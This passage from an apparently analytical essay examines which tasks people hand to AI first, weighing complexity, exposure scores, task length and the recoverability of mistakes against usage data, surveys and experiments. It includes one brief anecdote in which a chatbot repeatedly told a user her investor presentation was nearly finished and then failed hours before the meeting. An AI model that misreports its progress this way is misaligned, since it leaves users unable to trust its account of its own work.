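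American data for 1960 to 1998 fit these predictions. Routine work began to decline in the 1970s, mostly in the industries that adopted computers fastest. The shift away from routine work was too small to be statistically significant in the 1960s, before most industries had computers, but it sped up in every later decade. It also happened at every level of education, so more schooling can't be the main explanation. The model can account for about 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

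Language models don't fit this pattern. Autor, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2024), describes the core strength of computing before AI as the "faultless and nearly costless execution of routine, procedural tasks", and its weakness as work that needs tacit knowledge. Language models can do much of that work because they learn from examples, but they make mistakes even when the rules are explicit. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor argues that AI can combine rules with acquired experience, and so help more workers make high-stakes decisions now reserved for elite experts.

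The word "faultless" may explain why the older theory didn't need to account for the harm errors cause. A payroll program that follows its rules correctly makes fewer mistakes than a clerk, so under the hand-over rule, the harm a mistake would cause is no reason to leave the task with the clerk.

### Exposure scores

Machines can now do tasks that can't be reduced to explicit rules, so many economists rely on exposure scores instead. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues produced the most influential set in 2023. For each O*NET task, they asked whether a language model could at least halve the time needed without lowering quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is an average over its tasks. The most widely used ratings came from GPT-4, an OpenAI model.

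Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, point out that no data can settle whether half a point is the right credit for a task that can be sped up only with software nobody has built yet. Occupations scoring above 0.5 employ 5.5 million Americans if such tasks count for nothing and 74.1 million if they count in full.

Exposure scores don't measure how simple a task is. A task that takes days and requires a degree can score 1, while a physical task such as washing dishes scores 0 however simple it is. The scores can therefore be used to test only the second step of the argument, that people hand over tasks once AI can do them.

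The scores broadly separate the tasks people use AI for from those they don't. In a March 2026 paper on the labour market, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that 97% of Claude's use was for tasks scored 0.5 or 1. Tasks scored 1 made up 68% of the use, although GPT-4 gave that score to only 13.5% of tasks, by Mouchel and colleagues' count.

Among the tasks that AI could do, the scores are much less informative. They imply that AI could speed up 94% of tasks in computing occupations, but Anthropic found that Claude covered only 33%. (Anthropic counts a task as covered if people use Claude for it often enough at work, and gives the task less weight if they stay closely involved.) Authorising drug refills has a score of 1. Anthropic considers that score correct but has not observed Claude doing the task. Legal constraints, missing software or the need for human checks could all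 keep people from using AI for such tasks. A wrong refill is also hard to undo once the patient has taken the drug, but the data do not separate that reason from the others.

*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that observed use can severely understate what AI can do where organisations are slow to adopt it. This is a flaw in usage data as a measure of AI's abilities, but an account of which tasks are handed to AI first also has to explain the slow adoption.

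Mouchel and colleagues measured how much less informative the Eloundou scores become when only tasks rated as feasible for AI are compared. Of the 3,391 tasks they studied, 257 showed enough use of Claude to count as in use. When a random task in use was paired with a random task not in use, the task in use had the higher Eloundou score 76.6% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the 1,863 tasks rated as feasible, the figure falls to 54.3%.

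Even the 76.6% overstates how well the scores predict use, because the measure of use counts only tasks that the same scores already rate as feasible. Someone who used the scores only to sort tasks into feasible and infeasible, and tossed a coin for each pair of feasible tasks, would still rank 74.4% of all pairs correctly. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) raises the same objection to measures that combine exposure with use, and concludes that they can't serve as independent evidence of adoption.

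Newer ratings do somewhat better. Mouchel and colleagues had seven more recent models rate the same tasks, and a simple average of the ratings, which used no data from Anthropic, ranked about 65% of the feasible pairs correctly. The old scores therefore do poorly partly because they measure AI's abilities badly, and ability may matter more than they suggest.

Measures of AI exposure predict how occupations rank by AI use better than they predict the amount of use. *AI Exposure vs. Realized AI Usage* (Adhikari, 2026) compared seven such measures with Anthropic's usage data from March 2025 across 586 occupations. None explained more than about 13% of the variance in use, but their rank correlations with use were between 0.49 and 0.64, so they put occupations in roughly the right order. The share of variance explained is probably so low because use is very uneven, with programmers and software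 developers alone accounting for over 13% of the total use. Since the dispute is about order, the rank correlations are the fairer test, and by that test exposure is a respectable predictor.

Adhikari also lists occupations that use AI much less than their exposure would suggest, including payroll clerks, legal secretaries, data entry keyers and proofreaders. He attributes this to rigid software and compliance rules, but does not test the explanation. The difficulty of undoing mistakes could explain the low use among payroll clerks, whose mistakes go out as payments, but not among proofreaders, whose corrections an author can reject. Some of these gaps may have closed since. Anthropic's March 2026 paper put data entry keyers among the ten occupations that Claude covers most, though by a different measure.

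The scores may also predict well partly for reasons other than AI's abilities. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) cites Lambert and Schindler's argument that exposure measures are linked to remote work and the use of other software. If so, the scores partly identify people who sit at a computer all day, who would probably try a chatbot early anyway.

### Longer tasks and AI's failure rate

The first step of the argument is that AI fails more often at harder tasks, which a simple calculation can illustrate. If a task consists of steps that must all succeed, and AI gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes 90% of ten-step tasks, 37% of hundred-step tasks and almost no thousand-step tasks. Raising the success rate per step to 99.9% would let it complete 37% of thousand-step tasks. As AI improved, automation would then move from shorter tasks to longer ones.

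Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested this on ordinary office and professional work and found a much weaker effect. They took O*NET tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and collected up to two concrete examples of each, for a total of 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. Five language models from a pool of 41 attempted each example, and people with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would view them. A rating of 7 or more meant that the manager could use the answer without edits, and a 9 meant that it was better than an average worker's. In more than 60,000 evaluations, 60% of answers scored at least 7, and 27% scored 9.

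The raters also estimated how long each task would take a person, and most estimates were between one and ten hours. If one task was ten times as long as another, AI's odds of success on it were about 24% lower, which is equivalent to a drop from the average success rate of 60% to about 53%.

The field of work made a bigger difference to success than task length. Success averaged 69% for text tasks in installation, maintenance and repair, but 50% in legal work. At the average rate of decline, a task would have to become about a thousand times longer for success to fall by those 19 points. In half of the 22 job families, length made no statistically detectable difference, although some of these had too few ratings to reveal a modest one.

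METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had earlier found that success rates fall much more steeply as tasks get longer. Its tasks are mostly software and research problems with definite answers. When Mertens and colleagues re-estimated the relationship from METR's data, the slope was four times as steep, which would lower a model's success rate from 60% to 34% on a task ten times as long. Mistakes in the raters' time estimates could make a slope look flatter than it is, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference.

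The kind of work in the two studies probably explains more of the difference. Mertens and colleagues gave the models all the information they needed for each task and asked for an answer of at most 700 words. The models didn't have to open files or consult colleagues. The word limit should have hurt performance on the longest tasks most, so it can't explain the flat slope, but a job that takes a person four days rarely consists of a single written answer. METR's slope may well be the better guide for AI agents that carry out dozens of steps on their own. In that case, task length still limits what AI can do unattended, even though it hardly limits the quality of a written answer.

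The slope in this study is too shallow for task length to produce a clear order of automation. AI succeeds at many long tasks and fails at many short ones. Between mid-2024 and late 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to 70%, with similar gains on shorter and longer tasks. Under the hand-over rule, the labour saved on a task ten times as long will often outweigh a 7-point increase in the error rate, unless errors in the longer task are also ten times as serious.

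### Complexity in Claude's usage data

Mertens and colleagues measured what AI can do rather than which tasks people give it. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, has some of the most detailed public data on those tasks. For the January 2026 report, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from its chat service and a million requests from its API, which companies use to connect Claude to their own software. Claude itself labelled them, estimating, for example, how long each task would take a person, how many years of schooling someone would need to understand the request, and whether Claude had succeeded.

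In the API data, success fell from about 60% on tasks of under an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more, and the fitted line reached 50% at 3.5 hours. In chat, success fell more slowly with task length, and extrapolating the trend puts the 50% point at about 19 hours. Education also made little difference in chat, where success was 70% for requests that required less than a high school education and 66% for college-level ones.

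Anthropic suggests that chat does better on long tasks because people break them into smaller steps and correct Claude along the way. If that is right, length would reduce success most where nobody can correct an early mistake, and some of the apparent effect of complexity would come from how easily mistakes can be corrected.

Difficulty doesn't predict what people hand over to AI either. Anthropic calls an exchange "automation" when the user has Claude complete a task and does little beyond giving some feedback. The share of such exchanges was about the same whatever level of education the task required. The tasks people bring to Claude also tend to require more education than tasks in the economy as a whole, the opposite of what we would expect if people handed over simple tasks first. The most common task was correcting errors in software. Many users presumably checked the result before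 using it, so the figures are better evidence of what people try using AI for than of what it does unattended.

For its June 2026 report, Anthropic sorted conversations into more than 30 kinds of output and rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much decision-making users left to Claude. They left the least for calculations, translations and answers to questions, and the most for apps, websites, games and presentations. Kinds of output for which users left more decisions to Claude also tended to use more computing, with a correlation of 0.68. If computing is a rough measure of complexity, people delegate more decisions on complex work than on simple work.

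Part of this correlation probably arises because a translation leaves few decisions for anyone to make, and an AI that makes more decisions on its own usually generates more text. The ease of undoing mistakes doesn't explain the pattern, because a user can throw away a bad translation as easily as a bad website.

The product people used seems to have mattered more than the model behind it. Autonomy averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, than in chat and Cowork, its agent for office work. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more when doing the same kind of work. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but one instruction in Claude Code. When Anthropic compared only conversations with the same model, Sonnet, the difference was still 0.26 points. People who choose Claude Code may simply be more used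 to delegating. Either way, how much people leave to the AI depends on more than the task's complexity or the model's capability.

All of these figures come from one company's users, who are not typical workers. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) report that computing occupations account for 32% of Claude's consumer conversations and 52% of its business traffic, but only 3.4% of American jobs. They estimated AI's effect on employment ten times, changing only the source of the usage data, and the largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest. Replacing Claude's consumer data with its business data reversed the sign. A ranking of occupations by Claude use therefore partly reflects who uses Claude.

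Claude's users also choose what to ask, and they may avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail at. Those tasks would then be missing from the data, and success would seem to depend less on difficulty than it does. The success labels are also uncertain because Claude assessed its own work. Anthropic compared them with a human researcher's labels on a small set of conversations, and considers them reliable for direction but not for exact numbers.

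### Physical work and the limits of feasibility

Complexity still helps predict which tasks AI doesn't do at all, as long as it means difficulty for machines and not for people. In its March paper, Anthropic estimated that 30% of American workers are in occupations where Claude covers none of the tasks, among them cooks, dishwashers and lifeguards. Washing dishes takes little time or education, so by the usual measures of complexity it would be among the first tasks automated. The theory of Autor and colleagues fits this case better, because they class such work as non-routine.

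Exposure scores also usually rate physical tasks as less exposed than non-physical ones. Mouchel and colleagues checked them against a separate study of Microsoft's Copilot that had classified tasks as physical or non-physical. Given one task of each kind, the non-physical one has the higher Eloundou score 81.5% of the time, and the best of the newer ratings puts it higher 91.5% of the time. The classification didn't use Anthropic's data, so this test avoids the circularity of the comparison with Claude use.

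Feasibility is hard to judge for a task as a whole, though. Of 1,288 tasks that people are known to use Claude for, 304 are rated as not exposed at all on one of Mouchel and colleagues' indices. Most of these 304 include some drafting or paperwork, but the worker spends most of the time on something else. When a mechanic changes a tyre, for example, a chatbot can write the customer's invoice but can't do the physical work.

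Among the tasks that AI can do, neither a task's length nor the education it requires has reliably predicted which are automated first so far, and the newer exposure ratings have done so only weakly. Whether AI can do a task is also becoming less useful for predicting which tasks people hand over first, because AI can do more and more of them. If progress continues at its recent pace, which Mertens and colleagues regard as the fast end of what to expect, AI's success rate on most text tasks like those in their study will be 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on task length.

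## What usage data and surveys say about recoverability

Studies of AI use rarely record whether anyone could have undone a mistake. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer than most. It covers agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API traffic in late 2025 and early 2026. A tool call is a single action, such as reading a file or submitting a form. Claude used the surrounding instructions and conversation to estimate how risky each action was, how independently the agent was working, whether a person took part and whether the action was irreversible.

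Only 0.8% of the calls, about 8,000, appeared irreversible. A person appeared to take part in 73% of all the calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

These figures seem to fit the recoverability view well, since agents do almost nothing that people can't reverse. But they could look much the same if people ignored recoverability.

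### The missing base rate

Irreversible actions would have to make up a clearly larger share of computer work in general for the 0.8% to show that people keep them away from agents. Anthropic's sample can't provide that base rate, because it covers only what agents did. Most of what people do at a computer is reversible too. An office worker may open, type, move and save things thousands of times a day, but send only thirty emails and make one payment.

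Suppose h is the irreversible share of all the actions that people could hand to agents. Dividing the rate at which they hand over irreversible actions by the rate for reversible ones gives

(0.008 / 0.992) ÷ (h / (1 − h))

If h is 5%, the result is 0.15, so people hand over irreversible actions only about 15% as often as reversible ones, which would strongly support the recoverability view. If h is 0.8%, they hand over both equally often. If h is 0.4%, they hand over irreversible actions twice as often, and the same figure from Anthropic would count against the view. The office worker with 31 irreversible actions would have an h of just under 0.8% if the day contained 4,000 actions. Those numbers are invented, but the published data don't rule them out.

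The result also depends on counting calls instead of tasks. An agent might make 124 calls to read invoices, look up suppliers and compare amounts, then release a payment with the 125th. Only 0.8% of its calls would be irreversible, although the task ends in a payment that is hard to take back. Anthropic notes that sampling by call gives extra weight to work with many calls in a row, such as repeated file edits. The irreversible share could therefore be much larger in a sample of tasks.

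The large share of software work only partly explains the low share of irreversible calls. Even if all the irreversible calls were outside software, they would make up only about 1.6% of the calls there. Irreversible calls are therefore rare outside programming too, though the base rate there is also unknown.

Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. Claude judged each call from its immediate context, which reveals little about how long an error would go unnoticed. If an agent enters a wrong price in a database, anyone could reverse the change in seconds, but if nobody looks at the price for six months, hundreds of customers may have paid it.

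### Risk, complexity and human involvement

Anthropic also grouped similar calls into clusters and gave each cluster an average score from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means nothing happens if the action goes wrong, and 10 means it could do substantial harm. Few clusters scored high on both. That could mean people supervise agents more closely when the risk is high, but it could also be chance. If 5% of clusters were risky and 20% were highly autonomous, and the two were unrelated, only 1% would be both.

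The individual clusters are more informative, and their autonomy scores fit the severity of mistakes better than their reversibility. Agents that automatically send meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, and agents that trade cryptocurrency scored 7.7 and 2.2. Both clusters are among the most autonomous that Anthropic lists, even though nobody can unsend a reminder and a completed cryptocurrency transaction is generally final. Agents that install bug fixes in live web applications scored only 4.8 for autonomy, with a higher risk score of 3.6, although a team can usually go back to the previous version. If reversibility determined autonomy, the bug-fix agents should have scored higher for autonomy than the reminder agents.

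Three clusters are weak evidence, especially since Anthropic listed them because their scores were extreme. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether the trades were real or simulated, and it believes that many of the riskiest clusters were security tests. Still, the reminders suggest that people may not mind irreversible mistakes when the harm is small. The hand-over rule implies the same, because it depends on the average loss per error, L, which is very small for a wrong reminder.

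Apparent human involvement fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. One would expect the opposite if people trusted AI with simple work first. Anthropic offers two explanations: approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom. Both percentages are probably too high, because a manual check found that Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none.

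The drop in human involvement from 87% to 67% is evidence against complexity as a barrier to unattended use, but it isn't evidence that recoverability matters. Testing that would require comparing human involvement in reversible and irreversible calls, and the article breaks involvement down only by complexity. The overall figures don't settle the question either, because no person appeared to take part in 27% of the calls and only 0.8% were irreversible, so anywhere from none to all of the irreversible calls could have been unattended.

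### Stakes and the supply of agent tools

The tools developers build for agents are also evidence of what people let agents do. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools that developers had published by February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein separated tools that only read or analyse information from action tools, which change something outside the agent. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

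Stein examined whether high stakes discourage developers from building action tools, using a language model to match each tool to an O*NET task and then to an occupation. Stein measured stakes with an O*NET question about how workers' decisions usually affect other people or their employer's image, reputation or finances. Most action tools were for medium-stakes occupations, with relatively few at either end. But a curve fitted to the number of tools per occupation explained only about 3% of the variation. This weak relationship is probably not zero, since chance alone would produce one at least this strong only about 1.5% of the time.

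Finance is the main exception, because high-stakes financial occupations have far more action tools than the curve predicts. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the number of published programs that let agents make payments grew 34-fold, from 47 to 1,578, while the number of tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold. Developers evidently didn't wait to work on payments until they had dealt with more recoverable tasks. Stein also reports a trend towards cryptocurrency payments, which financial regulators worry offer fewer ways to reverse a transaction.

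Downloads are even more concentrated in software than published tools are. Software and IT tools make up 67% of published tools, and the programs that mainly offer them account for 90% of downloads. Tools for finance, business management and customer service make up 18% of published tools, but their programs account for only 5% of downloads. The gap could arise because irrecoverable mistakes put off users more than developers, since a company that installs a payment tool could lose money, while the developer who published it risks nothing. It could also arise because most people who download such tools are programmers, and Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

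The recoverability view is about tasks, so the weak relationship between an occupation's stakes and its number of tools is little evidence for or against it. Suppose a hospital pharmacist and a stock clerk each have ten tasks, and developers have built tools for the five most recoverable tasks in each job. The two occupations then have the same number of tools despite their different stakes, even though recoverability perfectly predicts which tasks within each job have tools.

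Developers may be avoiding high-stakes tasks without avoiding high-stakes occupations. Stein found that tools for high-stakes occupations typically support the lower-stakes tasks in those occupations. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions. There are exceptions, including tools for managing medication and filing taxes, and companies may have others that they don't publish.

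The tools' stakes ratings also seem too rough to detect much of an effect. Stein lists a tool that grades students in bulk as low-stakes and one that sends emails and manages permissions in an office suite as high-stakes, because each rating is based on an occupation rather than on the tool's action. Human raters agreed with the model's choice among the broadest task groups 78% of the time, but its matches to specific tasks were less reliable. Such errors tend to make a real relationship look weaker.

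The ratings measure how much is at stake, so even perfect ones would not show whether anyone could undo a mistake. Stein suggests that future work could classify actions by reversibility, among other things. That will be difficult for general-purpose tools, which made up half of all downloads by the end of the period. A tool that controls a mouse can rename a file or empty a bank account, so researchers would need a record of what the agent clicked to tell whether anyone could undo the action.

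### Indices that assume the answer

Some researchers have tried to predict which jobs AI will take over by combining its abilities with the consequences of failure. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, split 923 occupations into 2,087 work activities and had four language models score each activity. The technical score runs from 0 to 3 and reflects whether AI could do the activity by itself. The risk score runs from 1, for a minor inefficiency, to 4, for a serious lawsuit, and 5, for injury or death. A fixed formula turns the two scores into an automation index between 0 and 1:

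| Technical score | Risk 1–2 | Risk 3 | Risk 4 | Risk 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A task gets the score of its lowest-scoring activity, and an occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by their importance. Data scientists score highest, at 0.71, with editors just behind. Only 4.4% of occupations score 0.6 or more. Gao and Huang say the top occupations score high partly because mistakes in such work, like a faulty line of code, can usually be corrected.

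This ranking can't be evidence that risk holds back automation, because that assumption is built into the formula. An activity that AI can do perfectly has an index of zero if its risk score is 5, whether or not companies have already automated it. Gao and Huang tested how much the ranking depends on the exact numbers in the table by recalculating it for companies that tolerate more risk and for a world with stricter regulation. The results correlated with the original ranking at 0.99 and 0.98. But risk lowers the index in all three versions, so the high correlations show only that the size of the penalty barely affects the ranking.

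The lowest scores aren't good evidence about risk either. Dishwashers and floor sanders score 0, presumably because the models treat the physical work as something AI can't do, not because mistakes in those jobs are dangerous. It would be more useful to rank occupations with and without the risk scores and see which ranking better matches the order in which companies have adopted AI.

Gao and Huang also had a panel of 31 experts rate 100 of the activities. On the activities where the language models disagreed most about risk, the models' average score was 2.51, while experts in law, management and related fields gave 2.86. In interviews, these experts described risk levels 1 to 3 as degrees of inconvenience, but lawsuits and deaths as a different kind of boundary. If managers think the same way, they may keep a task with people once its possible harm passes a certain severity, even if nearly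 all of its mistakes could be undone.

In 2023, Pizzinelli and colleagues built a related index for the International Monetary Fund to estimate whether AI is likely to support the workers in an occupation instead of replacing them. The index combines O*NET's Consequence of Error rating with other factors, such as responsibility for other people's health. A high error rating raises an occupation's score for complementarity, but it can't determine the result alone, as a risk score of 5 can in Gao and Huang's formula. The index is limited as evidence in the same way, because it is built on the assumption that grave errors keep people in the job. The error rating also measures severity, so even a correct forecast from the index would not show that recoverability matters.

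### What people say they would hand over

In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) surveyed online workers in the United States about 100 tasks, from diagnosing cancer to cleaning the house, and collected about 1,000 responses. Each person rated one task and then chose how much of it to leave to AI, on a four-point scale from none to all. Half imagined doing the task themselves, and half imagined asking someone else, such as a doctor, to do it. The table shows how strongly some of the ratings correlated with willingness to delegate to AI.

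| Rating | Own task | Someone else's task |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's ability | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Trust that the AI shares one's values | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Social skills needed | −0.30 | −0.29 |
| Creativity needed | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| Effort needed | not significant | −0.12* |
| Expertise needed | not significant | −0.12* |
| Harm if the task fails | not significant | −0.11* |

(* no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests)

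People who trusted the AI's ability were much more willing to delegate, with a correlation of 0.59 that accounts for 35% of the variation in answers. The harm from failure made almost no difference, with a correlation of −0.11 that accounts for about 1%. Two other ratings of risk, how likely an unpredictable situation was to make the task fail and whether someone would have to answer for mistakes, were little better as predictors.

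This result counts against the view that people delegate according to how bad a mistake would be, but it counts equally against the view that simple tasks go first. Effort and expertise, which are close to what researchers usually mean by complexity, predicted willingness to delegate no better than harm did. Social skills and creativity did predict it, perhaps because people in 2019 thought machines lacked them.

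Lubars and Tan didn't ask whether anyone could undo a failure, and some of their examples show why people might not care. Respondents gave reading bedtime stories to their child an average of 1.8 on the four-point scale and scheduling an important business meeting 3.0, even though a parent can correct a misread sentence on the spot and a badly scheduled meeting can waste several people's morning. People keep reading the stories themselves because they enjoy it. A company deciding who should process invoices has no such reason, so surveys about private life may understate how much the consequences of mistakes matter to businesses.

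People seem to apply stricter accuracy standards to AI at work than in their personal lives. Besanson and Todeschini (2026) surveyed 300 English-speaking adults in September 2024 for *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*. Among the 170 who answered both questions about accuracy, 24.1% said it was extremely important for AI tools to be accurate at work, and 8.8% said so for their personal lives. Including those who answered "very important", the figures were 67.0% and 32.9%.

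Besanson and Todeschini expected this gap partly because errors in private life are often minor or reversible, but they didn't measure whether that was the respondents' reason. People may also want more accuracy at work because mistakes do more damage there, or because they have to answer to a boss. The survey also doesn't show that stricter standards lead people to use AI less.

Interviews can bring out reasons that rating scales miss. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 interviews with people who worked in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector or had studied those who did. Several interviewees were more comfortable with AI for low-stakes work such as administration than for decisions that affect patients. Professionals hesitated because they feared lawsuits, damage to their reputation and losing their licence, particularly since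 it was often unclear who would be liable for an AI's mistake.

The interviews suggest that the severity of mistakes alone doesn't explain which uses of AI professionals adopt. Lawyers use AI to search large collections of documents, even though missing a relevant one can have serious legal consequences for them. Doctors could save a lot of time by using similar tools to review patients' histories, but the interviewees said they seldom do. Yu and colleagues point to doctors' confidence in their own judgement, their doubts about the tools' safety and the well-tested aids medicine already has. Lawyers' clients also benefit from faster work because they pay by the hour.

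One interviewee from the public sector trusted AI with spreadsheet formulas because a wrong formula doesn't work when someone types it in. This reason concerns verifiability, but the mistake is also trivial to undo. The interviewee didn't have to decide which of the two mattered, and neither do most people who use AI for such work. With only two to six interviewees per field, the study is more useful for finding possible reasons than for ranking them.

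### How people react to errors

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that tested whether people use AI less after it makes mistakes. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. Depending on the group, one, three or five attempts failed, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid real money for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

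The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids did not differ significantly between errors on easy diagrams and errors on hard ones (23 cents against 25). The researchers had expected people to be put off more by failures on easy tasks, since those make an AI's behaviour seem less predictable.

Participants' bids varied less with the error rate than the hand-over rule would suggest. A participant who expected the tool to fail as often as it had in the demonstration, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 or 25 cents depending on the error rate, a range of 20 cents. The actual range was 6 cents. This may be partly because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool in the bidding round, so they may have expected to cause some failures themselves.

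Every failure in this experiment had the same cost: the participant paid for the tool and got no reward. The results therefore support the part of the rule about error rates, but they don't show whether people would bid more if they could undo a failure.

Serious mistakes don't necessarily stop people from using AI in daily life. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. Those who felt AI had made them more capable didn't significantly change their habits after errors, even consequential ones. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It reported several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using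 the chatbot.

Beacock and colleagues conclude that people weigh such failures against the overall benefits they see in AI. This is limited evidence that the harm from errors has little influence on use. The business owner discovered the problem in time to do the work herself, so in the terms used here her mistake was severe but recoverable. She might have felt differently if she had discovered it in front of the investors. The study also recruited only people who were using chatbots every day, which excluded anyone who had given up after a disastrous error.

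### How to test the claim

A proper test would need separate ratings of complexity, verifiability, severity and recoverability for tasks from many occupations. The recoverability ratings should come from people who do the work. Gao and Huang's experts agreed closely with language models on what AI can do (a rank correlation of 0.88) but much less on risk (0.53 to 0.57, depending on the group), so ratings from a model alone would be cheap but hard to trust. Researchers could ask workers about the last ten mistakes they remember instead of asking for a score. For each mistake, workers would report how long it took someone to notice, what the repair cost and what harm remained. The answers would give rough values for the detection rate (q), the cost of repair (R) and the harm from a missed error (H). Because people remember only the mistakes that somebody noticed, researchers would need audits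 to estimate the rest.

Workers should describe how things were before their company started using AI, because the company may have added backups or approval steps so it could hand the task to AI.

The other half of the data would be dates: when people in the company first tried AI on the task, when it began doing most of the work and when its output first took effect without approval. The recoverability view makes its clearest prediction about the last of these. Statisticians have a standard way to analyse such dates, called a hazard model. For this purpose it could take the form

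h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁ × complexity + b₂ × verifiability + b₃ × severity + b₄ × recoverability)

where h(t) is the chance that a company hands over a task in month t if it hasn't done so already, and h₀(t) is the chance for an average task in that month. If all the ratings have the same spread, the coefficients are comparable. A b₄ of 0.7, for example, would mean that a task one standard deviation more recoverable than another is about twice as likely to go to AI in any given month. The claim that recoverability matters more than complexity then amounts to saying that b₄ is larger than b₁, ignoring their signs. Giving each company its own h₀(t) would ensure that the model compares tasks within companies, so that a bold company with mostly recoverable work doesn't distort the result.

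AI's error rate on each task, measured at several dates, would be a valuable addition, but it belongs in a second version of the model. Complexity delays automation largely by making AI fail more often, so including the error rate from the start would hide much of complexity's effect and make recoverability look like a better predictor than it is. The hand-over rule also predicts that once AI makes fewer mistakes than people, the tasks where mistakes do the most harm should start to be handed over first. The second version could test this prediction, which is hard to explain in any other way.

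Verifiability poses the biggest statistical problem because it tends to correlate with recoverability. If the correlation between the two ratings were 0.9, a study would need about five times as many tasks to estimate b₄ as precisely as if they were uncorrelated (1 / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.3). At a correlation of 0.5, it would need only a third more. Researchers should therefore look for tasks that rate high on one and low on the other, such as bank transfers, which are easy to check but hard to reverse.

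Changes in the rules could separate the effect of recoverability from that of task difficulty even better. Suppose some banks start holding first payments to a new recipient for 24 hours and others don't. The hold makes a wrong payment much easier to stop, but doesn't change how hard it is to make the payment or compare the account number with an invoice. If business customers of the banks with the hold then let AI make payments unattended sooner than those of the other banks, recoverability would be the likely reason.

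The same idea would work in a laboratory. Anthis and colleagues' bidding experiment could be repeated with two groups. One would lose 20 cents for every failure, and the other would lose a dollar but get it back 80% of the time. The average loss is 20 cents in both groups, so the hand-over rule predicts equal bids. Higher bids in the second group would mean that people value the chance to undo a mistake beyond what it saves them on average. Lower bids would suggest that the size of the possible loss worries them more. A third group that never got the dollar back would show how much recoverability matters when it reduces the average loss.

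Usage data like Anthropic's could also help if researchers applied the same labels to records of what employees in the same companies do themselves, which would supply the missing base rate. They could then compare how often agents and employees take irreversible actions within one kind of work, such as handling invoices, and how often a person approves reversible and irreversible actions before they take effect. If agents were as likely to release payments without approval as to edit drafts without it, despite making more mistakes than people at both, that would be strong evidence against the recoverability view.

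## Why software came first

Software's large share of agent activity seems to give only weak support to the view that tasks are handed to AI first when mistakes are easy to undo, because software also suits AI in many other ways. For the same reason, its early lead is weak evidence for any other single explanation.

### How programmers undo mistakes

A programmer usually makes a change on a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't affect the main version of the program. They save the change in commits, recorded sets of edits that they can later reverse. When the change is ready, they open a pull request, asking colleagues to review it and merge it into the main version. The company later releases the merged code to production, the version its customers use.

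Programmers have safeguards at each stage, which help with different parts of recovery:

| Safeguard | What it does | Part of recovery it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Version control | Stores every saved state of the code | Repair |
| Automated tests | Run the code and compare the results with the right ones | Noticing |
| Test environment | Runs the new version away from real customers | Containment, noticing |
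| Gradual release | Gives the new version to a few users first | Containment, noticing |
| Rollback | Puts the previous version back into production | Repair, containment |
| Backups | Keep copies of the data | Repair, lasting harm |

Apart from backups, these tools reduce lasting harm mostly by keeping faults from reaching customers, and none of these tools can undo the leak of a customer list.

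The undo command often matters less than how many customers have the new version and how soon the company notices a fault. Suppose a fault would corrupt 1,000 orders an hour if every customer had the new version. If the company releases to 1% of customers and notices the fault after an hour, it has 10 bad orders to correct. If it releases to everyone and notices after a day, it has 24,000, even though the same command rolls back the release in both cases.

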